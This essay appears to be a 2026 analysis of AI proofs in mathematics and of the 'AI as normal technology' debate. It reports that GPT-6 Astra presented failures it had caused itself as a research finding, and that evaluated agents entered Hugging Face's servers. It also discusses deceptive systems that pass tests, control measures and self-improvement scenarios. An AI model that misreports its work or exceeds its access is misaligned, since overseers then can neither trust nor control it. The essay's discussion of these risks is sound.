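A few successes might be flukes or come from problems that happen to suit machines, so a count across many problems is better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures fame, not difficulty, but famous problems are the ones that many people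 have already tried to solve.

A skeptic might suspect more narrowly that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, but among djbinder's top 300 problems they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. The October release had almost the same share, 78 of 372. The suspicion was a reasonable guess in the summer. A single case is enough to refute a general claim, and a fast machine might find one by trial, while a proof needs an argument that covers every case. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations from late July, of a 30-year-old conjecture and of one by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell that had stood for 153 years.

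That release also shows how often the model failed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong.

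The title of that post was a joke. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, added a note when people on social media took it literally and scolded him for demeaning the systems with a term from 2021. The mistake is understandable, because the phrase was still in serious use, but the joke works only if a stochastic parrot couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. The main critics of the proof made other objections and didn't argue that a stochastic parrot could prove it.

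### How much the human did

Gary Marcus, who had called GPT-3 a bloviator, replied two days after the announcement in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the result amazing but objects to those who credit it to AI alone. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it without Alpöge, who "didn't just type in a prompt" and wait. He seems right about this proof. Sumner's attempt in August was closer to typing in a prompt, and it failed.

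However, the images of copying are about what a model can contribute, and good guidance doesn't make a copier produce new ideas. If Alpöge had dictated the whole argument and Claude had only typed it up, the proof wouldn't count against the images. But he says Claude supplied dozens of surprising steps. Lean can't confirm this, since it checks a proof regardless of who wrote which part, and Anthropic gains if Claude looks brilliant. Still, few mathematicians would play down their own share in proving the Riemann hypothesis. The unit distance result and most of the October ones involved far less guidance, so Marcus's objection doesn't apply to them.

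Marcus adds that nobody has yet drawn general lessons or new techniques from the proof, though he was writing on the third day it was public. His better point is that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people wrote over years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He draws a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force and turned out to have few other uses.

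Brute force plays some part, since OpenAI used $15 million worth of computing on Navier–Stokes, by Grossman's account. But the solutions to ten problems that it announced on August 1 took only about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, and the October ones cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Deep Blue was also built for chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model that programmers use every day. And the comparison is inconsistent with the images of copying, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov by working out moves for itself, which an autocomplete is not supposed to do.

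Marcus's point about checking suggests a better limit on AI's success than his chess comparison does. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, as saying that the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky have very different views of AI, and they disagree about how much of the world can be reliably checked, but both expect the success to extend as far as such checking does.

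### Whether an unreadable proof counts

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a different objection, which would apply even if Claude had worked alone. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They say proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle check them personally and so doesn't have to take anybody's word for the theorem. Real proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation of why they work anyway is that someone could convert them into complete formal ones. On that view, a readable proof is an approximation of a formal ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a new ideal that puts understanding first.

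Many mathematicians want much the same. Aaronson expects they won't be satisfied until they have explained and rebuilt the ideas for themselves, which may take years. According to The Decoder, Tao warned at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that results could start arriving faster than people can digest them. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the ideas in the October papers would lead to all sorts of new things once the relevant mathematicians understood them.

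This is a serious argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't support the images of copying, because nobody needs to understand a proof to know that it wasn't on the web beforehand. If anything, those images would lead people to expect text that reads well but may be false, whereas Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof is certainly correct but nobody could read it.

"Empty" is also too strong for 2026 as a whole. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand, and nine mathematicians understood the unit distance proof well enough to vouch for it. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the Riemann proof, and this happened quickly. On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that this version is correct too. It is still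 very long, but short enough for people to start work on.

### Asking the questions

Another reply is that AI can answer questions but can't come up with good ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who campaigns against the race to build stronger AI, heard it from a fellow researcher at a party less than a week after the announcement. The researcher said that AI lacks real creativity, which is why no AI has ever thought up a question on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) complains that people are moving the goalposts more frantically than ever. He jokes that once AI has started to enclose the Sun in solar collectors, the same colleague will say that real intelligence means colonizing the galaxy.

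He also argues that no AI could have met the standard yet, because a mathematical question becomes prestigious through a social process that takes years, and the best models have been doing independent research for less than a year. The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports him. Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few vain attempts, because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. The problem became famous largely because of what later mathematicians built on it.

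The August result about the zeros is a small sign that models can find questions on their own. Anthropic says that it was an unintended by-product of the request to try the hypothesis, and that Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper names Claude as its author but credits Sumner with posing the original problem and guiding the work.

It is fair to move the goalposts after admitting that the earlier goal has been met. The claim about questions holds up better in a more modest form. Researchers at Epoch AI asked models to discover a new way of training AI that would match a recent human invention the models had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, although the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The task had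 a clear measure of success, but the models had to decide for themselves what was worth trying.

### Work that nobody can check by machine

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's jobs. In October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders used the standard they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better at clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples.

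One of GPT-6 Astra's failures would have fitted easily into the 2021 parrot paper. In a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The November round covered newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) again found that none of the six met the standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These results appeared three days before the Riemann proof. Two of them, the reused ideas and the reliance on first attempts, are close to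 what someone who saw the models as autocomplete would have predicted.

Part of the contrast comes from differences in reporting. News coverage of mathematics includes the breakthroughs but not the failed attempts, whereas Epoch published every score. If OpenAI had reported its October run as Epoch does, the main result would have been that its model made no real progress on about 90% of the problems.

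Training probably explains some of the rest. Developers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof or a working program, but no program can judge whether a research plan is interesting or a chart is clear. Without such a reward, pretraining is likely to pull the model more strongly towards the usual answer. The gap may narrow task by task. Epoch dropped one exercise, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

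Reusing ideas is not always a sign of copying, either. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick, replacing a curved space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. He also repeats the common saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks and uses them again and again. For him, the creativity lay in seeing that an old trick would work where nobody had tried it.

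### Which readings fall

The parrot metaphor fails as a description of what models can produce. A system that stitched phrases together haphazardly could not write a proof that passes several independent checkers, and Bender's remark that correct output is correct "just by chance" can't be true of such a proof. This doesn't affect her claim about reference. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recounts that David Hilbert defined a proof in the early twentieth century as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A proof in that sense is pure form, so a model can write one without its words having to connect to things such as coconuts or bears. The warning that fluency proves nothing also still holds, and GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is a recent example.

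The autocomplete metaphor still describes how models produce output, one token at a time, and it helps predict where they drift when nothing checks them. It is wrong if it means that a model's next word is whatever people would probably have written. Nobody had written about a chain of theta lifts as long as the square root of the sum, and according to Alpöge, it astonished an expert who had spent weeks on the problem.

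The blurry JPEG metaphor fails if it means that everything in a model's answer was on the web in sharper form, because the Riemann proof was not. It holds up better as an account of where the materials came from. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in the proof, and a model could only have learned that number theory from what people wrote.

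## AI as normal technology: what Narayanan and Kapoor claim

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they are describing how a technology and a society affect each other. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is now. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't contradict their view, though anyone who still calls a language model a parrot has to explain them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, had already written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that don't work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't rule out that it could transform the economy. They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species with plans of its own, which is common among both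 people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool. The prediction is that AI will change the economy over decades and stay under human control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The prescription is that people should treat AI as they have treated other powerful technologies. The description could be right about AI in 2025 even if the prediction turns out to be wrong by 2035. The prediction also depends partly on whether people follow the prescription, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the future depends on what institutions choose to do. If governments ignored their advice and lost control of AI, the prediction would be wrong, but the advice might still have been good.

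### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic argument on a chain of causes that runs from invention to diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. In their view, benefits and harms come mostly from people using AI, so the speed of invention matters less than most people think.

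Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, divided diffusion into two stages and gave every stage an example, a measure and some obstacles:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable results, the last mile of development |
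| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and norms |

The obstacle to invention matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they say their economic argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They think AI researchers follow fashion, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

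AI products take longer to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since it could lose practice games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely put vastly more cars on the road at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in most serious applications. Much of the knowledge in an organization is unwritten, so an AI system would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

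In the riskiest uses, the AI in practical use lags decades behind research. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used transformers, the type of network behind language models.

They also discuss a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it less useful because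 by then the doctor already suspected the condition. The case supports their point that testers overlook faults in complex models. It is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool when researchers found how badly it worked.

### Why factories waited for electricity

The last obstacle in the chain is the organization, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. In 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors supplied about 78%. Devine (1983) calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of all.

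A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners built several floors around the engine and put certain machines close to it. Materials therefore followed the layout of the belts instead of moving directly from one step to the next.

At first, factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs and the new motor halved the power bill, total costs would fall by only 1.5%, and every worker would do the same job in the same place as before.

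The large gains from electricity came when owners redesigned their factories. Once each machine had its own small motor, it could stand anywhere, so owners could build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers gained autonomy, and firms had to hire and train them differently. Learning to run such a factory took experiments in many industries. The economic historian Paul David, whose research Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that the gains from electric dynamos did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

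Even doubling the motor's efficiency would not have shortened the wait much, because the obstacles were the building and the habits of the people in it. Narayanan and Kapoor think many improvements in AI will likewise do little to shorten the wait.

The comparison with electric motors is weak in one respect, because a motor can't plan a factory, whereas an AI agent might help a firm reorganize, or do a whole job without fitting into the old organization. Firms can also try software without tearing down a building. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laws, unwritten knowledge and the need for trust would remain obstacles. They would probably be right, but no one can infer from the history of motors how long those obstacles will last.

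### Exam scores and useful products

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor say the score is remarkably little evidence of whether it could practice law, because the exam gives most weight to knowing the law and least to skills that are hard to test in a standard format. The general problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

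Law also shows why the problem is hard to fix. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to turn into a benchmark because it has clear right answers, but automating it would change little. A machine that prepared court filings well would transform the profession, but that work requires judgment, and good lawyers disagree about strategy, so there is no agreed correct answer to score it against. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to score, the less likely it is to resemble professionals' everyday work.

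A model may also be able to do a task without doing it reliably. An agent that got 95 out of 100 travel bookings right would have an excellent benchmark score, but a company that used it for 1,000 bookings a day would give about 50 customers a day the wrong flight or hotel.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise building the product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. They wrote in 2025 that such studies usually found modest benefits, with AI helping workers more than replacing them, although copywriters and translators had lost many jobs. Epoch AI ran tests of this kind on its own staff's work, and no model met its standard for an employee, even though models were solving open problems in mathematics that year. That contrast fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, though it may shrink as developers find ways to score more kinds of work automatically.

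### Intelligence, power and who does the work

People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, often place animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with future AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a clear definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone one with a single scale. They also think the comparison should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

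Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI alone would surpass those people, so they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the move it suggests, because chess rewards fast calculation. They think few real tasks are like this. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge overall.

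The disagreement therefore depends on how many tasks resemble chess. If many do, a person supervising an AI will match its performance only by agreeing with it, and will have little control over it.

The distinction between intelligence and power also divides the usual argument about losing control of AI into two steps. First, more capable systems gain more power, and then powerful systems act against people's interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, or getting a system to act as its makers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the first step by limiting what systems can access.

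Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with methods from older branches of engineering. Auditors can examine a system before firms use it, monitors can call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of least privilege, which comes from computer security, a program gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that answers customers' emails would have no access to the payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers soon approve everything without looking, or their firm loses business to one that skips the review.

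Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of supervision and of specifying exactly what one wants, which is surprisingly laborious. Factory work changed about as much when machines took over manual labor. They expect markets to drive the change, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

Narayanan also used radiology to show how hard it is to predict which jobs will disappear. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

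### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little incentive. They see one serious exception, a company so large that its failure would do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. They regard this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

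Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often been in arms races, cutting corners on safety to compete, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did. Such races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the safer ones have been more successful. Waymo has the strongest safety record and leads the market, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

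Social media went the other way, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large gap because armed forces may have the strongest reasons to race.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is planning a sales campaign or a fraud. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore either blocks legitimate work or misses criminals. They would rely mainly on downstream defenses, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

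Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster without anyone intending harm, a speculative risk. They mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements showed that it would miss. Nuclear war isn't a speculative risk in this sense, because it depends on decisions people haven't made yet, which more observation can't reveal.

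But a speculative risk can still be large. Before the new measurements, 2% was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor support more research into AI risks, so they could agree with this, but calling a danger speculative can easily make it sound like one to ignore.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more direct reason for doubting that a misaligned system could do catastrophic harm. In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would come to trust such a system. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and that its owners would shut it down long before they gave it anything important to do. Similarly, they think agents built like the boat program that circled for points would be more ineffective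 than dangerous in the real world. They regard deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly later, as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

This argument depends on early failures being small and staying contained. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were still being evaluated, a stage when failures are supposed to be harmless.

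Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, which people cause by using AI to pursue their own interests.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

These two views of the danger lead to opposite policies. Governments might concentrate AI in a few closely watched companies to defend against a superintelligence, or spread it more widely to defend against people who misuse it for profit or power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because a step that reduces one danger may increase the other.

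Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing such risks, in which a planner treats a 10% chance of harm U as a certain harm of 0.1 × U and compares that with the cost of preventing it. An insurer can do this for car accidents because there are records of millions of them, and a poker player can do it from the rules of the game. There are no such records of AI catastrophe and no precise model of it, so they regard the probabilities people give as personal judgments, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

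Their own policy is resilience, which means acting before anything goes wrong to limit the damage when it does. They group the measures under four headings:

1. protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labor markets
2. building up knowledge and technical skill in government, including through transparency rules for AI developers
3. setting up early warning systems, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers
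4. encouraging competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

They think the first three would help whatever AI becomes. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. This is a substantial concession, because nobody can take back a model once its parameters are public.

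The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that it would make people depend on a few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone.

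In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's policy. He accepted their view of jobs and growth but thought the dangers of AI justified "extraordinary" government action. They replied that a measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, and it was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months.

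In the same reply they conceded that slow diffusion gives no protection against criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganize. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They believe it often does, since defenders can use it to find and fix their own weak points first. That balance could change with each new model, and one could accept everything they say about electricity and still think they are wrong about misuse.

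Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, largely agrees with them but thinks they rely too much on resilience. He wanted more about the few investors who stand to profit from AI and how that will shape its use. He also thinks the phrase "normal technology" rightly puts the burden of proof on those who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology. That is a sensible starting point, though the burden shrinks as evidence emerges that AI is unusual.

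### Predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences, and suggest watching how quickly new uses spread. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

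The prediction about forecasting rests on irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave and the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and average 0.21, while someone who said 60% would average 0.22. Chance accounts for almost all of the second forecaster's error, so even a perfect machine could do only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor think that good teams of human forecasters are already near this limit. They allow that minor human failings, such as overconfidence, leave some room for improvement, but admit that it isn't clear how much.

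Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, replied that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, since human ability includes tools, and people can forecast better with better polls and with AI itself. This answer makes their prediction harder to test. The best human team could tie with an AI system by copying its forecast, which would not show that people were any good at forecasting.

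Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion is limited to getting people to act "against their own self-interest". They criticize experiments in which people lost nothing by being persuaded, or lost only a £20 bonus that went to charity, since many people give to charity anyway. A chatbot that reliably talked people into ruinous decisions would refute their claim, but one that changed somebody's opinion about tariffs would not.

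### Clarifications in 2025 and 2026

The word "normal" misled many readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Few people had expected chatbot companions or the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health, and Narayanan and Kapoor think social effects like these will keep surprising people. Ideally, they wrote, *AI as Normal Technology* would have been titled "AI as Technology", but that title would not have expressed their opposition to the idea of superintelligence.

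Narayanan and Kapoor also told readers not to adopt their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. They had predicted slow effects, not slow progress, so a weak model didn't support their view and a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it. By that reasoning, the proofs of 2026 don't count against it either.

This makes the thesis harder to refute, partly because it claims less. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, where the guide appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim "very weak" and almost a tautology to those who share it. They say its core is the causal framework, not any specific effect AI might have. Hardly anyone would deny that a technology affects society through its use. The more interesting claims, that the obstacles will take decades to overcome and that people will remain in control, could turn out to be false.

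If the normal technology thesis fails, recursive self-improvement is the most likely reason. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains that the *AI 2027* team expects it within two to ten years and thinks it would remove the obstacles that normally slow a new technology. In 2025 Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that even self-improvement would follow the usual pattern, because an AI system that rewrote its own code would still need customers, permits and data from the physical world. The September guide made the same argument, but a footnote acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor's whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

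That condition had moved into the main text by July 9, 2026, when Narayanan addressed the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made future effects very different from past ones. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried, because he thought no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everybody out of work. He expected jobs to change radically, and told his audience of AI researchers to build skills that complement AI.

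The 2026 wording is better because it specifies an event that could overturn the framework. But it also makes the claim more conditional than it was in 2025, and it doesn't explain how to recognize the discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. If they are right, there will be no clear date when the "until" condition is met, and people will have to judge whether it has been met by how much of the research AI systems are doing and whether the results are reaching the economy faster.

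## Normal technology tested: adoption, forecasting, persuasion and AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, so nobody can confirm their main prediction yet, but events could already count against it. AI might spread through workplaces much faster than computers did, or beat trained people at tasks where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up. AI companies might also speed up their own research so much that the old patterns stop applying.

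### How fast people are taking up AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on how one measures it. They cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet 20% after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this comparison misleading because most people used AI only now and then. It played a part in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, as the figures they quote imply, productivity across the economy rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. Computers were also expensive in the 1980s, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

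*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes the comparison. It argues that AI is more like social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, than like the PC. A survey of adults also doesn't count the AI that companies build into their own software.

Later figures come mostly from the AI companies, which have reason to publish flattering ones, but revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eight times a year when he wrote in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is its current rate of sales extended over a year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times report summarized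 by Willison (2026). OpenAI's had passed $40 billion.

Together that is roughly 0.1% of world output, which is small for a technology said to be transforming the economy. But at the rate Anthropic grew between May and July, its sales would increase about sevenfold in a year. If both companies grew at that rate for two years, their sales would exceed 4% of world output. Either growth slows a great deal, or the effects become large much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

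The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well, which fits their view better. Customers who don't need the strongest model won't hurry to adopt it, however capable it is.

Programmers have gone furthest in adopting AI, and few other occupations come close yet. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. People who use its Claude Code agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At the same 25% gain, someone who spends half of a 40-hour week this way would be 12.5% more productive, far above the 2024 estimate for the whole economy.

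The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the way people are taking up AI completely normal, "and boring even". Drawing on decades of sociology, he describes adoption as a social process in which people learn from early adopters what is possible, try it themselves, and keep using what they find useful. Hype encourages experiments, but people ultimately trust their own experience. Most wait until a tool's usefulness is obvious and somebody can explain it easily. Vinsel also told a conference of historians that AI is plainly useful for their research.

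His account is persuasive about how people decide but less informative about how long they take, because the same ordinary process took decades to spread dishwashers and a few years to spread smartphones. The evidence so far shows that AI has reached users faster than the PC did, but that they don't yet spend many hours using it.

### What the extra output amounts to

In an early study of AI at work, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, gave experienced programmers real tasks and let them use AI on some of them. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, according to METR's progress report for June to August 2025. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

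He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, counted output instead. They followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so there was no obvious loss of quality. But the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so useful output may have risen by less. Vinsel would call this a decision by managers, who can move faster than individuals choosing for themselves.

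Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper end, that is more than twice as much code per release. People still have to decide what to build, check it, and find users for it. Even at Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Factory owners similarly saw limited gains when they bought an electric motor but left the shafts and belts in place.

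Failures also reduce the gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after measuring how often Claude succeeds, using two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes alone, or 15 with Claude, including the time to check the answer. If Claude always succeeds, the person saves 45 minutes. If it fails one time in three and the person then has to start over alone, the average time rises to 35 minutes and the saving falls to 25. Anthropic also found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, so the savings are least certain on long tasks, where they would be largest.

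The employment figures are harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Since April 2023, the country has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs and added 4.4 million other jobs. According to Axios, the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report points to AI as a possible cause.

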